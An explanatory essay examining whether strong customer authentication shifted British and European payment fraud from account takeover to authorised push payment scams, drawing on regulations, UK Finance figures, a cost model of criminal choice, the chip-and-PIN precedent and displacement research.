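# Did stronger bank security move fraud from account takeover to tricked payments, and what does that predict for AI agents?

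## Two kinds of payment fraud and the rules that separate them

Payment fraud is the theft of money through cards, cheques or bank transfers. British and European law divides it according to whether the account holder consented to the payment, which affects who bears the loss, among other things. Since 2019 regulators in Europe have required banks to make it harder for strangers to get into customers' accounts. According to one common account, criminals then stopped breaking in and began persuading account holders to send the money themselves. If that is right, it may be a warning for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as purchases on a user's behalf), because delays and requests for human approval are similar checks.

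Two invented customers, Joan and Martin, each lose £2,000. Joan uses the same password everywhere. A criminal buys it in a batch stolen from a shopping site, logs in to her bank account while she is asleep and sends the money to an account he controls. Martin's password is safe. A man phones him, claims to be from his bank's fraud department and says thieves are emptying his account, so he must move his savings to a "safe account" at once. Martin opens his banking app, types in the account number the caller reads out and approves the transfer with his fingerprint.

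Joan's loss is unauthorised fraud, meaning a payment that a criminal makes without the account holder's consent. It is also an account takeover, since the criminal gained control of her account and acted as its owner. Martin has fallen for an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a bank transfer that the account holder makes because a criminal has deceived them about the payee or the purpose. ("Push" means that the payer's bank sends the money on the payer's order, whereas in a card purchase the seller's side collects it.) UK Finance, the British banking trade body, makes the same distinction in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which puts losses for 2025 at £703.4 million for unauthorised fraud and £576.4 million for APP scams. The report's closest measure of what happened to Joan is remote banking fraud, meaning unauthorised transfers through internet, telephone or mobile banking. The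 "account takeover" row in its tables covers only card accounts.

The law separates the two kinds of fraud by a narrow test. Under regulation 67 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, the main British statute on the subject, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form and by the procedure agreed beforehand with the bank. The payer's reasons for consenting do not matter, nor does whether what he believed was true. Martin followed the procedure, so he authorised the payment, although he would never have made it had he known who was on the telephone.

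Unauthorised fraud, the category Joan's case falls into, can also involve deception. Criminals talk customers into reading out one-time passcodes, the short codes a bank sends to check that the customer is the one logging in or paying. According to UK Finance, they then use the code to make a single purchase or to register the victim's card in a digital wallet. The industry counts these cases as unauthorised fraud because the criminal places the order. If Martin's caller had asked for a passcode and made the transfer himself, Martin's £2,000 would have been counted as unauthorised fraud too. A count of APP scams therefore misses some of the people criminals tricked.

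### What strong customer authentication checks

Strong customer authentication (SCA) is the European and British rule that payers must prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Regulation 100 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* requires banks and other payment firms to apply it whenever a customer logs in to an account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud, such as changing security settings.

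The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the detailed technical standards, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The standards sort authentication factors into knowledge (a password or PIN), possession (a registered phone or card reader) and inherence (a fingerprint or face). The bank must keep the factors independent, so that a thief who breaks one has not also broken the other.

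At login, the customer's app might ask for a PIN and also confirm that it is running on the phone the bank registered earlier. If both factors pass, the system generates an authentication code, often one the customer never sees, which the bank accepts only once. If the attempt fails, the customer is not told which factor was wrong, so a thief cannot guess them one by one. The bank must block access after at most five failures in a row and end the session after five minutes without activity.

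Remote payments must also meet a requirement that the standards call dynamic linking. The bank shows the payer the amount and the payee. When the payer approves, the system produces a code tied to both, which becomes invalid if either changes. This is meant to stop software that sits between the customer and the bank and swaps in a different account number after the customer approves. *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, part of the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, contains the same requirement.

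This works well against Joan's criminal, who has her password but not her phone and so fails at the login. It does nothing against Martin's caller, because Martin approves the payment himself, with his own phone and finger. The screen correctly shows him £2,000 and the account number he has just typed. Dynamic linking then ensures that the money reaches exactly that account, which belongs to the criminal. As the FCA explains to consumers, authentication is how a bank establishes "that it's really you", and the purpose of SCA is to stop a fraudster who pretends to be the customer. A passed check is good evidence of who approved a payment and which payment they approved, but it doesn't show what someone told them beforehand.

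The European Commission lets firms waive the check for some payments. Remote payments of up to €30 are exempt until the payer has made five in a row or has spent €100 since the last full check, and contactless payments of up to €50 are exempt under similar limits. Firms may also waive the check for payees whom the customer has put on a trusted list, for repeats of an identical regular payment and for transfers between a customer's own accounts at one bank. The widest exemption covers larger remote payments that a firm's monitoring software scores as low risk, as long as the firm's overall fraud rate stays under a set ceiling. A criminal can therefore avoid SCA without breaking it, either by finding a payment that falls under an exemption or by getting the real customer to approve the payment.

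### When the rules took effect

SCA reached online banking well before online shopping. The rules have applied in Britain since 14 September 2019, according to the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication*. Britain was still in the EU then, and the same standards took effect across the Union that day. The FCA gave banks an adjustment period for online banking, and its notice *Act now* set the end of that period at 14 March 2020. After that date, firms that failed to comply faced full supervisory and enforcement action.

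Online card purchases took two years longer. The FCA first gave card firms and shops extra time because many were not ready, then added six months because of the coronavirus crisis. It later extended the resulting deadline of 14 September 2021, and the FCA's *Deadline extension for Strong Customer Authentication* set 14 March 2022 as the latest date for full compliance. In the EU, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which wrote the technical standards, let national supervisors delay enforcement for online card purchases until 31 December 2020. This is consistent with the EBA (2025) describing SCA as a requirement introduced in 2020.

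These dates are deadlines. Banks could comply months early, and many customers were already using an app with a fingerprint check before any rule required it, so SCA didn't begin on a single day. Any comparison of fraud before and after has to allow for this gradual adoption.

The British government plans to take the SCA requirements out of the technical standards so that the FCA can write its own, according to the FCA and PSR's *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*. A&O Shearman's *UK modernising payment services regulation* attributes the plan to the government's finding that SCA had reduced fraud but had also burdened customers.

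### Who bears the loss

Joan should get her £2,000 back almost immediately. Regulation 76 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* requires her bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and reports them in writing. She must tell the bank without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest. If she denies having made the payment, the burden of proof is on the bank, and a record that someone used her credentials is not necessarily enough.

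Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss when a criminal has stolen or misused her card or other means of payment. She bears all of it only if she acted fraudulently, or if she broke her duty to protect her credentials on purpose or through gross negligence. If the law required strong customer authentication (SCA) and her bank did not ask for it, she owes nothing unless she committed fraud herself. Similarly, a seller or its payment provider that will not accept SCA has to compensate the customer's bank. These rules gave firms a direct financial motive to adopt SCA.

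Martin had no equivalent claim, because the refund duty covers only payments that the payer did not authorise, and he had authorised his. Much of Europe still applies this rule. The EBA and the European Central Bank jointly report that users bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent bank transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024, mainly because scams tricked them into making the payment.

Britain has since moved away from it, in two steps. From 2019 a voluntary scheme, the Contingent Reimbursement Model code, set standards for refunding scam victims, but it bound only the firms that signed up. Then in October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made reimbursement compulsory for Faster Payments, the network that carries most British transfers in near real time. The Bank of England did the same for CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments. The terms appear in Frontier Economics'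 *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study that the PSR commissioned:

- Victims can recover up to £85,000 per claim. More than 99% of reimbursable claims over Faster Payments fall within that cap.
- The firm that received the money is liable for half of the reimbursable loss, and the firm that sent it for the rest. Under the voluntary code the receiving side had carried no such fixed share.
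- The sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100.
- The victim has to claim within 13 months.
- The firm can refuse if the victim fell short of the "consumer standard of caution", which asks customers to have regard to relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer requests for information and agree to police reporting where the firm requires it.

If Martin met that standard, he would get back at least £1,900, and the firm that held the criminal's account would owe Martin's bank half of the reimbursable sum. This split is the main change, because a bank now loses money when it gives accounts to criminals as well as when it fails to protect its own customers.

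The rule has limits that a criminal can learn. It protects individuals, very small businesses and charities, and it applies only to payments between British accounts. It does not cover civil disputes, such as a quarrel over the quality of goods, or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. It also generally excludes transfers between two accounts in the same person's name, though these can qualify if the victim did not control the receiving account. If the caller had first persuaded Martin to move his £2,000 to a crypto exchange and then taken it from there, his bank could have declined the claim. UK Finance's APP figures cover more than the rule does, including international transfers and businesses of every size, so part of the loss they record was never eligible under the rule.

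### Checking the name on the account

Another British measure, Confirmation of Payee, compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account before any money moves. The receiving bank reports whether the names match, and the payer's app displays the result. If they don't match, the payer sees a warning but can usually go ahead anyway.

How much the name check helps depends on the kind of lie. In what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a genuine party but the money goes to a criminal. The standard example is a house buyer who receives an email with "new" bank details for her solicitor. She types the solicitor's name, but the account belongs to somebody else, so the check has a fair chance of stopping her. Scams by criminals who pose as bank staff also fall into this group, although a caller who still has Martin on the line can tell him to expect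 a mismatch and invent a reason for it.

In a malicious payee scam, by contrast, the victim pays the party they meant to pay, but that party is a criminal. Suppose Martin had sent his £2,000 to a man selling a van that did not exist. The name would have matched. The same is true of fake investments and romance scams, where the victim trusts the payee and, according to UK Finance, tends to pay despite on-screen warnings. In these cases, every check described so far can work correctly while the customer still loses the money.

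### Displacement and its opposite

Criminologists use the term displacement for crime that moves to another target, method, place or time because a control blocked the first one. This is what is supposed to have happened between Joan's kind of fraud and Martin's. Gangs that struggle to get past one bank's logins may turn to another bank's customers (target) or wait for a weekend, when fewer staff are watching (time). Forged cards are a clear example of movement between places. Chips made them almost useless in British shops, and UK Finance reports that criminals now typically use them in countries that have yet to adopt chips. Some writers also count a switch to a different offence as displacement. The claim about SCA is mainly that the same thieves changed their method of getting the same money.

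The word "because" makes that definition hard to meet. If scams rose after 2019 for other reasons, such as faster payments or more time spent online, then takeovers could fall and scams could rise without any displacement. Displacement is also rarely total. Suppose a new login check stops £100 million a year of takeovers and the thieves recover £30 million of it through scams. Total fraud falls by £70 million. But the banks would have refunded nearly all of the £100 million, whereas without a reimbursement rule the £30 million falls mostly on people like Martin. Account holders as a group therefore end up worse off, even though criminals steal less.

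Diffusion of benefits is the opposite of displacement, and occurs when a control also reduces crimes it did not target. SCA could plausibly have this effect. The European Commission requires firms that apply it to run software that checks for unusual payments, taking into account the amount and known fraud patterns. A bank that installed the software to catch the criminal in Joan's case might also notice that Martin, who has never sent more than £200 to a stranger, is about to send £2,000 to an account he has never paid before. One control can cause both displacement and diffusion, in which case the loss figures show only their net effect.

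## The case that stronger authentication moved fraud onto account holders

Before the SCA deadline, FICO, an American company that sells fraud-detection software to banks, raised the idea that SCA would push criminals towards APP scams. Firms were then still preparing for PSD2, the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which introduced the SCA rules. *Will PSD2 Increase Authorised Push-Payment Fraud?* starts from the gap that Martin's caller exploited and argues that if SCA makes other frauds harder, criminals will look for something it doesn't cover.

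FICO asked, but did not answer, whether fraudsters might settle on APP scams. Its one firm prediction, that "we can expect an imminent rise in authorised push-payment fraud", was based instead on the spread of real-time payments, which get the money to criminals faster. FICO also sells fraud detection, so it has a commercial reason to warn of new kinds of fraud.

### What regulators and banks claim

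By 2024 the EBA was describing the shift as something it had observed. In an opinion on new types of payment fraud, the EBA (2024) first credited SCA with a real success: as firms adopted it in 2020 and 2021, the average fraud rate on card payments fell by between 40% and 60% by value. It then wrote that "unsurprisingly, fraudsters have started to adapt their techniques". Because SCA worked against the theft of credentials, more complex frauds had appeared or become more common. The EBA described three of them:

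- In manipulation of the payer, the criminal persuades the customer to make the payment, as Martin's caller did.
- In a mixed scam, the criminal steals the customer's login details and enters the payment order himself, then talks the customer into approving it.
- In an enrolment scam, the criminal uses stolen details to register his own phone as the customer's second factor. He can then take over the account and make several payments.

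Only manipulation of the payer is an APP scam. In the other two, the criminal places the payment order, so by the British definition they are unauthorised fraud. An enrolment scam ends in a complete account takeover. Some of the criminals who adapted to SCA were therefore still breaking into accounts, with unwitting help from the customer.

The EBA found that banks often report mixed scams as manipulation of the payer and treat the payment as authorised. In some countries, banks commonly treated every payment that had passed SCA as authorised, even after a deception, and refused to refund it. SCA can therefore move losses onto account holders even if criminals go on robbing the same accounts. Suppose a thief has Joan's password but now needs her phone as well. He rings her and says the approval request on her screen is a security test, so she taps "approve". Without SCA, he would have taken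 £2,000 without involving her, and her bank would have refunded it. With SCA, he takes the same £2,000, but a bank that regards a passed check as consent leaves her with the loss. This supports the claim that SCA shifted losses to customers. It also means that some of the recorded growth in European "authorised" fraud is account takeover that banks recorded as authorised payments.

In December 2025 the EBA and the European Central Bank made this case more cautiously. They said that SCA still works against "the fraud types it was designed to mitigate", but that in newer types of fraud, criminals often target payments exempt from SCA or manipulate users into authenticating. SCA's benefit was plain for card payments, but they called it "less clear" for bank transfers.

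That counts against the displacement claim, which requires SCA to have kept thieves out of bank accounts. But comparing transfers with and without SCA can't settle the matter, because a successful scam is usually a transfer that passed SCA. According to Payment Expert (2025), which reported on the same data, manipulation of the payer made up more than half of fraudulent transfers by value in 2024. Scams on that scale among the authenticated transfers could hide a real fall in takeovers.

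The British trade body UK Finance makes this claim in its report on the first half of 2026. As The Paypers summarises it, UK Finance says that investment in authentication, behavioural analytics and fraud detection is making older methods harder and pushing criminals towards scams in which victims make the payments themselves. APP losses rose 22% on the year before, while unauthorised losses fell 2%. But authentication is only one of the three controls UK Finance credits, and the figures only partly fit the claim, because remote banking fraud, the closest measure of account takeover, rose 15% over the same period.

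UK Finance also has an interest in this explanation. It wants technology and telecoms firms to contribute to the cost of prevention, a demand that is easier to make if banks have secured their own systems and the criminals have gone elsewhere. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) quotes Ruth Ray, UK Finance's managing director for economic crime, as saying that criminals on online platforms and telecoms networks "target and manipulate victims before a payment is ever made". The explanation may still be true, even though it supports UK Finance's demand.

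BioCatch, which sells software that looks for signs of fraud in how customers behave online, makes the strongest claim. In a commentary on the EBA's opinion, it called SCA a "double-edged sword" that effectively stopped account takeover but led to more social engineering (manipulating people into handing over money or information), after which banks refunded less. BioCatch also said the EBA's main finding was that APP scams had overtaken account takeover as the most common fraud, but the EBA doesn't rank the three types it describes.

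In a foreword to UK Finance's annual report, BioCatch says that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose 62% in 2025, while malware and remote-access attacks declined. This fits the idea that criminals prefer deceiving people to exploiting technical flaws. But the rise came five years after the SCA deadline for online banking, which is late for a first response to the rule.

### A model of the criminal's choice

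None of these organisations sets out why a blocked thief would become a scammer and not simply give up. A short formula helps. Suppose a criminal judges each method by its expected return per attempt:

expected return = success rate × amount stolen − cost of the attempt

The cost includes buying stolen data, the criminal's time and the use of an account to receive the money. The figures in the table and in the examples after it are invented.

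| Method | Success rate | Amount stolen | Cost | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover before SCA | 2% | £4,000 | £20 | £60 |
| Account takeover after SCA | 0.3% | £4,000 | £20 | −£8 |
| APP scam, before and after SCA | 1% | £5,000 | £30 | £20 |

Before SCA, a hundred takeover attempts produce two successes, which bring in £8,000. The attempts cost £2,000, so the average profit is £60 an attempt. A hundred scam attempts produce one success and an average profit of £20 an attempt, so a criminal who can do both chooses takeover. After SCA, a takeover attempt loses £8 on average. The criminal can now switch to scams, which still make £20 an attempt, or stop.

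SCA can have this effect even if it is far from perfect. Halving the original success rate to 1% cuts the return from takeover to £20, the same as a scam, and at 0.5% takeover returns nothing.

Criminals differ in skill, which is why some ran scams even before SCA. A caller who succeeds 2% of the time makes an average of £70 per attempt, so he already preferred scams to takeovers and carries on as before. Someone who is good with stolen passwords but persuades only one person in 200 would lose £5 per attempt, so he quits. The criminals who switch are reasonably good at both. Even some of these will leave, because their return has fallen from £60 to £20. Someone who could make £40 for the same effort by selling fake concert tickets would have chosen takeovers before SCA, but will now sell tickets.

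Suppose that criminals in one country make 1,000 takeover attempts and 200 scam attempts a week, stealing £80,000 through takeovers and £10,000 through scams. SCA is then introduced and stops the takeovers. Criminals switch 600 of the 1,000 takeover attempts to scams and abandon the rest. If the average loss per scam attempt stays at £50, weekly scam losses quadruple to £40,000, but total fraud falls from £90,000 to £40,000. Even if all 1,000 attempts had become scams, the total would have been £60,000.

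Even if no fraudsters had switched to scams, eliminating takeovers would have raised the scam share of losses from 11% to 100% without any extra victims. A rising scam share is therefore weak evidence of displacement. A convincing case also needs a rise in the amount lost to scams at about the time takeovers become harder.

A scam returns £20 both before and after SCA, so the rule gives newcomers no reason to start scamming. If scams grow by much more than takeovers shrink, or attract people who never broke into accounts, something else has probably made them easier, cheaper or more lucrative.

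This result assumes that a criminal who switches makes as many attempts as before. If the thieves wanted to keep their old income of £60,000 a week, they would need 3,000 scam attempts at a return of £20 each, which would take £150,000 from victims. The model also keeps the success rate fixed, although people improve with practice. If displaced thieves wrote better scripts and raised their success rate from 1% to 1.5%, the return would rise to £45 and scamming would start to attract newcomers. In that case, SCA would have increased scams by more than the fraud it stopped. Growing public wariness or better bank monitoring would lower the success rate instead.

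Criminals can also respond by stealing less at a time from more people. UK Finance says that one-time passcodes and SCA have driven down the average loss per case, even though criminals still get round them. In its figures for remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post, the average loss fell from about £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled. SCA can't explain the whole fall in the average, which was already down to about £170 in 2021, before the final British deadline for applying SCA to online card purchases.

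### The precedent of chip and PIN

British banks had been through something similar with payment cards. Until the early 2000s, shops read a card's details from a magnetic stripe and the customer signed a receipt. Criminals could copy the stripe onto a blank card or forge the signature on a stolen one. In 2004 the banks began introducing chip and PIN, which combined a chip that was much harder to copy with a four-digit code.

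Fraud shifted within a year. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2005) reported that total card fraud fell from £252.6 million in the first half of 2004 to £219.4 million in the first half of 2005. Over the same period, fraud on internet, phone and mail-order purchases, where the shop never sees the card, rose from £70.2 million to £90.6 million. APACS, then the banks' payments association, said that chip and PIN had forced fraudsters online. Online banking fraud, the kind SCA would later target, also rose.

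In these figures, remote card fraud rose by £20.4 million while all other card fraud fell by £53.6 million. Even if displaced criminals caused the whole increase, it replaced only about 38p of every pound of fraud that disappeared elsewhere. For 2005 as a whole, losses on cloned cards fell 25% and losses on lost and stolen cards fell 22%, while remote fraud rose 21% to £183.2 million, according to Pinsent Masons.

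Total card fraud passed its 2004 peak in 2007, according to American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections*, and remote fraud grew 37% that year. By 2008, remote fraud made up 54% of all card fraud.

Some of the rise in remote fraud would have happened without chip and PIN. More people were shopping online and more businesses were taking cards remotely, as APACS pointed out in The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*. Electronic Payments International reported that remote fraud rose 243% between 2001 and 2008, while online shopping rose 524%, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion. Relative to online spending, remote fraud fell by almost half.

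Counterfeit cards are better evidence of displacement. Losses on them were £129.7 million in 2004, according to Pinsent Masons, and fell the next year. By 2008 they had risen to £169.8 million. APACS attributed the vast majority of the 2008 losses to copies of British cards used in countries without chip cards, so the growth of online shopping can't explain the rise.

Chip and PIN looks better over a longer period. Card fraud fell 28% in 2009, to £440.3 million, and losses at British retailers were 67% lower than in 2004, according to Electronic Payments International. Counterfeit fraud kept falling as other countries adopted chips, and UK Finance puts it at £4.7 million in 2025. Remote purchase fraud persisted, and at £423.5 million it made up 71% of British card fraud in 2025.

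The industry has since judged chip and PIN favourably. UK Finance credits the chip with the long decline in counterfeiting. Santander's *Tackling Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2022) calls for a new "chip and PIN moment" against APP scams, meaning common rules and data-sharing that would design the fraud out of the payment system. Banks and their trade bodies paid for chip and PIN and published most of the figures on it, so they aren't neutral judges. Still, their figures show that fraud fell in shops and grew elsewhere.

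The precedent makes displacement after SCA more believable, since British criminals had already got around one strong control. It is less useful for predicting what happens next. When card fraud moved online, the industry could add more identity checks, first the voluntary schemes Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode and eventually SCA. Cardholders were also largely protected in the meantime because banks refund nearly all remote card fraud, whereas neither an identity check nor the refund rules protected Martin.

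## The case that scams grew for other reasons

SCA could stop many thieves and still not be the cause of the growth in scams. Confidence tricks are much older than online banking, and several changes since the late 2000s have made them easier to run on a large scale. Those changes alone might have made scams grow, even if banks had never strengthened their logins.

### What made scams easier

The earliest of these changes was faster bank transfers. When a transfer took days, a victim who had second thoughts overnight could still ask the bank to stop it. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Which? authorised push payments super-complaint* (2016), a reply to a formal complaint by the consumer group Which?, gives near-instant payments as one reason for the growth of APP scams, as FICO did. The share of British adults who banked online had also doubled, from 30% in 2007 to 60%.

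If slow transfers let banks recover half of the stolen money in the model of the criminal's choice, the average scam attempt brings in £25 instead of £50, which is less than the £30 it costs. Faster payments would make scamming profitable without any change in bank security.

But instant payments would also help the criminal who takes over Joan's account. Before SCA, a takeover attempt earns £20 on average if half the money is recovered and £60 if none is. Both crimes become more profitable, and takeover still earns more than scams. Instant payments can therefore explain why fraud grew, but not why criminals would come to prefer scams.

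Online platforms are a better explanation, because they make victims easier to find. UK Finance reports that 66% of British APP cases in 2025 began online. It also says that much investment fraud starts with social media adverts and that purchase fraud often starts on marketplace sites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m*. A fraudster advertising a non-existent van needs no stolen password or knowledge of bank systems. Purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, made up 71% of APP cases in 2025, with an average loss of £671. They were also common before SCA. One large bank told the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) in 2016 that they made up about 65% of the push payment scams it had seen in the past year.

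The 66% of cases that began online accounted for only 32% of losses, while the 17% that began by phone or text accounted for 28%. The figures also depend on what victims tell their banks, and victims don't always know where a scam began. UK Finance cannot check individual cases and says the numbers aren't definitive.

The share of cases that began online fell from 78% in 2022 to 58% in the first half of 2026, but much of the fall comes from a rise in cases whose origin nobody could trace. These made up 1% of all cases in 2022 and 11% in 2025, and Minfin's *У Британії втрати від платіжного шахрайства сягнули майже £660 млн* (2026) reports 21% for the first half of 2026. Among cases with a known origin, the online share fell only from about 79% to 73%.

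Supporters of the displacement explanation can reply that where a scam begins shows how the criminal reached the victim, but not why he took up scamming. A gang that SCA had shut out of bank accounts would advertise on the same sites as other scammers. Platforms also contribute to unauthorised fraud. UK Finance describes criminals who advertise discounted goods through fake social media profiles. When a customer orders something, the criminal buys it from a genuine shop with a third person's stolen card details and keeps the customer's money. The loss counts as card fraud, although it began with the same kind of advert as a purchase scam.

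The pandemic's effect is harder to separate from that of SCA because Britain's first lockdown began nine days after the FCA's SCA deadline for online banking. People who had done some of their shopping, dating and banking in person now did almost all of it online. APP cases rose by 27% between 2020 and 2021, and either cause could explain that increase. The pandemic is a weaker explanation for the further rises in 2022 and 2023, after restrictions had ended.

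Artificial intelligence is a plausible cause of the growth in scams, since software that writes fluent messages or imitates a voice cuts the cost of each attempt, but the evidence is thin. Convincing AI text and voices became cheap only after 2022, too late to explain the jump in 2021. Which? nevertheless blames AI for much of the growth. Responding to the 2025 figures, it said that advances in AI had made scams "more sophisticated than ever", and it also accused technology companies of letting fraudsters operate freely on their platforms. Barclays research quoted by LBC found that 78% of British adults believe AI has made scams more convincing, but this measures public opinion rather than fraud. AI also helps criminals break into accounts, for example by producing fake faces that pass a bank's identity checks.

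### The missing years before 2020

A rise in scams after SCA is weak evidence without a record of scams before it, and almost no such record exists. On 23 September 2016, Which? made a super-complaint to the PSR, a procedure that obliges a regulator to respond within 90 days. It argued that people tricked into bank transfers had too little protection. It proposed either making banks refund them or making banks meet new standards and pay when they fell short.

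To judge whether either remedy was proportionate, the PSR first had to know how many scams there were. Financial Fraud Action UK, which published the banks' fraud statistics, covered card fraud, cheque fraud and unauthorised transfers, but not APP scams. None of the payment system operators that the PSR asked collected figures either. The PSR therefore put together estimates from several sources:

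| Basis of the estimate | APP scams a year |
|---|---|
| Crime Survey for England and Wales | 43,000 |
| Cases reported to the police, as estimated by Financial Fraud Action UK | 47,000 |
| Records of the few large banks that could supply them, scaled up | 48,000 |
| Survey of about 2,000 adults | 855,000 |

The last figure is about eighteen times the one above it. It rests on the 2% of respondents who said they had fallen for an APP scam in the past year, only about 40 people. The bank figure is also weak because only a few of the six largest providers could separate out their APP cases, and the PSR had to assume the rest of the industry was similar. The PSR called the data "of poor quality" and said it couldn't measure any trend. It declined to pursue either remedy Which? had proposed for the time being, partly for lack of evidence, and agreed with Financial Fraud Action UK that the industry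 would start to collect and publish proper statistics.

Those statistics don't allow a clean comparison of authorised fraud before and after SCA, which took effect in September 2019. UK Finance says that comparable figures don't exist before 2020.

The voluntary refund code, which also dates from 2019, may have distorted the early years of the series by encouraging more victims to report scams. A victim who expects no refund has little reason to call the bank and admit to an embarrassing mistake. Suppose that criminals carry out 500,000 scams every year. If victims report 10% of them, banks record 50,000 cases. If a refund scheme raises the reporting rate to 20%, banks record 100,000, even though the number of scams hasn't changed. The gap between the PSR's estimates suggests that there may have been many unreported scams that refunds could have led victims to report.

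Nobody seems to have measured how much of the recorded rise came from better reporting, but it probably inflated the number of cases more than the sums lost. In the PSR's survey, 88% of victims had paid less than £1,000, whereas the average loss in the banks' own records was around £3,000. If the scams that went unreported were mostly small, better reporting would add many cases but relatively little money, which makes it a poor explanation for a large rise in losses.

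The same 2016 evidence also supports the view that stronger security displaced fraud. Five payment firms told the PSR that APP scams had become more common in recent years. One said that unauthorised fraud used to be more prevalent, but that it had seen more and more APP scams over the previous two years. The PSR heard that stronger security on internet banking, including two-factor checks, had led criminals to target customers as the "weakest link". On this account the displacement was real, but it was already under way three years before SCA became compulsory in 2019.

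This is testimony, not measurement, and the firms had a financial interest in presenting customers as the weak point because they stood to lose money if the regulator made them liable. One firm credited the decline in stolen logins to software that spots unusual patterns, which is a different control from asking for a second factor. If stronger security did push criminals towards scams, authentication may have been only part of the reason.

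### Deceived customers in the unauthorised column

Another objection is that the categories separate similar frauds. A criminal who tricks a customer into revealing a one-time passcode deceives her much as Martin's caller deceived him, yet her loss counts as unauthorised. The label matters to her because UK Finance (2025) says that customers receive a full refund in more than 98% of unauthorised cases. Remote-access fraud, in which the criminal takes control of the victim's device, and bank impersonation also fall near the boundary between authorised and unauthorised fraud.

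Most of the fraud that criminals commit with coaxed passcodes is recorded as remote purchase fraud. SCA seems to have reduced this type of fraud until criminals learned to get around it. Cases fell from 2.43 million in 2021, the year before the final SCA deadline for online card purchases, to 2.13 million in 2023. According to FF News (2023), UK Finance credited SCA and passcodes when losses in the first half of 2023 were the lowest in eight years. Finextra then reported a 26% rise in cases in the first half of 2024, and cases reached 3.20 million in 2025, 50% more than in 2023. Losses that year were £423.5 million, slightly higher than in 2021.

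Criminals needed more cases to take that money, because the average loss per case kept falling, from £169 in 2023 to £132 in 2025. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* suggests that criminals had to target more people because banks were catching problems earlier. Which? suggests that criminals may deliberately choose small payments to avoid attention. Both could be true, and in either case the controls limited what a criminal could take from each victim. Card spending also grew, and card fraud of all kinds fell from about 6.3p per £100 spent in 2021 to about 5.7p in 2025.

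The number of deceived customers depends partly on how common the passcode problem is. UK Finance relies on feedback from its members and gives no figure for the share of remote purchase cases in which a customer was tricked into sharing a passcode. If it were just 8%, there would have been about 256,000 such cases in 2025, more than the 248,070 APP cases that banks recorded. Counting them as scams would change the loss totals much less, since all remote purchase fraud together cost less than APP scams did that year.

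A sceptic can use this evidence against the claim that fraud moved from unauthorised to authorised payments, because much of the adaptation stayed within the unauthorised category. But the same evidence supports a broader claim, that stronger security changed criminals' methods even where it didn't change the statistical category or who bore the loss. Once a stolen card number was no longer enough, criminals went after the cardholder, who could supply the missing code.

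Open banking, which lets customers pay straight from their bank account through another firm's app or website, has a similar mixture. Open Banking (2026), the body that runs the British standards, reports that APP fraud makes up more than two thirds of cases and that banks regard social engineering as the main driver, though the banks' comments are anecdotal. Still, customers approve these payments with their bank, so a high share of deception would be expected if criminals now find it easier to trick customers than to get past the login.

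Remote purchase fraud changed direction again in the first half of 2026. The Paypers reported that cases fell 19% and losses fell 10% from a year earlier, after industry campaigns warned customers never to share passcodes. The campaigns may have caused the drop, but the only evidence is the timing. Because cases fell faster than losses, the average loss per case rose by about 11%.

APP cases rose 25% in the same six months, which is consistent with displacement, but APP losses rose by about £57 million while total unauthorised losses fell by only about £7 million. Thieves who were just replacing lost income would not have produced a rise eight times as large as the fall. Unauthorised fraud might have grown without the banks' defences, in which case more criminals switched to scams than the £7 million fall reflects, but something else probably contributed to the growth in scams too.

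### How often blocked crime moves

Criminologists have spent decades checking whether crime moves when someone blocks it. The best-known count comes from a 2009 review by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers of situational prevention, meaning measures such as better locks or lighting that make a particular crime harder to commit. They found 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement or for its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls beyond the measure's target. According to a summary by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 checks in these evaluations and diffusion in 27%. Where crime did move, the amount tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

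According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers went through each check and recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The 26% is the share of checks they marked as consistent with displacement, not the share of blocked crime that reappeared elsewhere or the chance that a new measure will fail. A small rise in burglary two streets away could count, whatever had caused it. The checks aren't independent, since each evaluation supplied between five and six on average. The Center recommends the figures only as a general guide.

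Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, a review of police operations that concentrated on small areas. They found that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. Crime also fell in most of the places next to the targeted areas, although the researchers could not test this result statistically.

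These findings are a good reason to doubt that blocked fraud always moves to another target or method. They fit the first year of chip and PIN, when remote card fraud replaced only part of the fraud that disappeared elsewhere. But most of the research concerns physical places, and the 2011 review covered only movement from one area to another. The claim about SCA concerns a change of method, which researchers have studied much less. A burglar who moves to another estate has to travel there, learn its streets and find a buyer for stolen goods, while a fraudster can target another bank's customers, or people in another country, without travelling. He can also buy a script that someone else has already tested. This makes displacement easier online than on the street, so a low displacement rate for burglary may be a poor guide to the rate for bank fraud.

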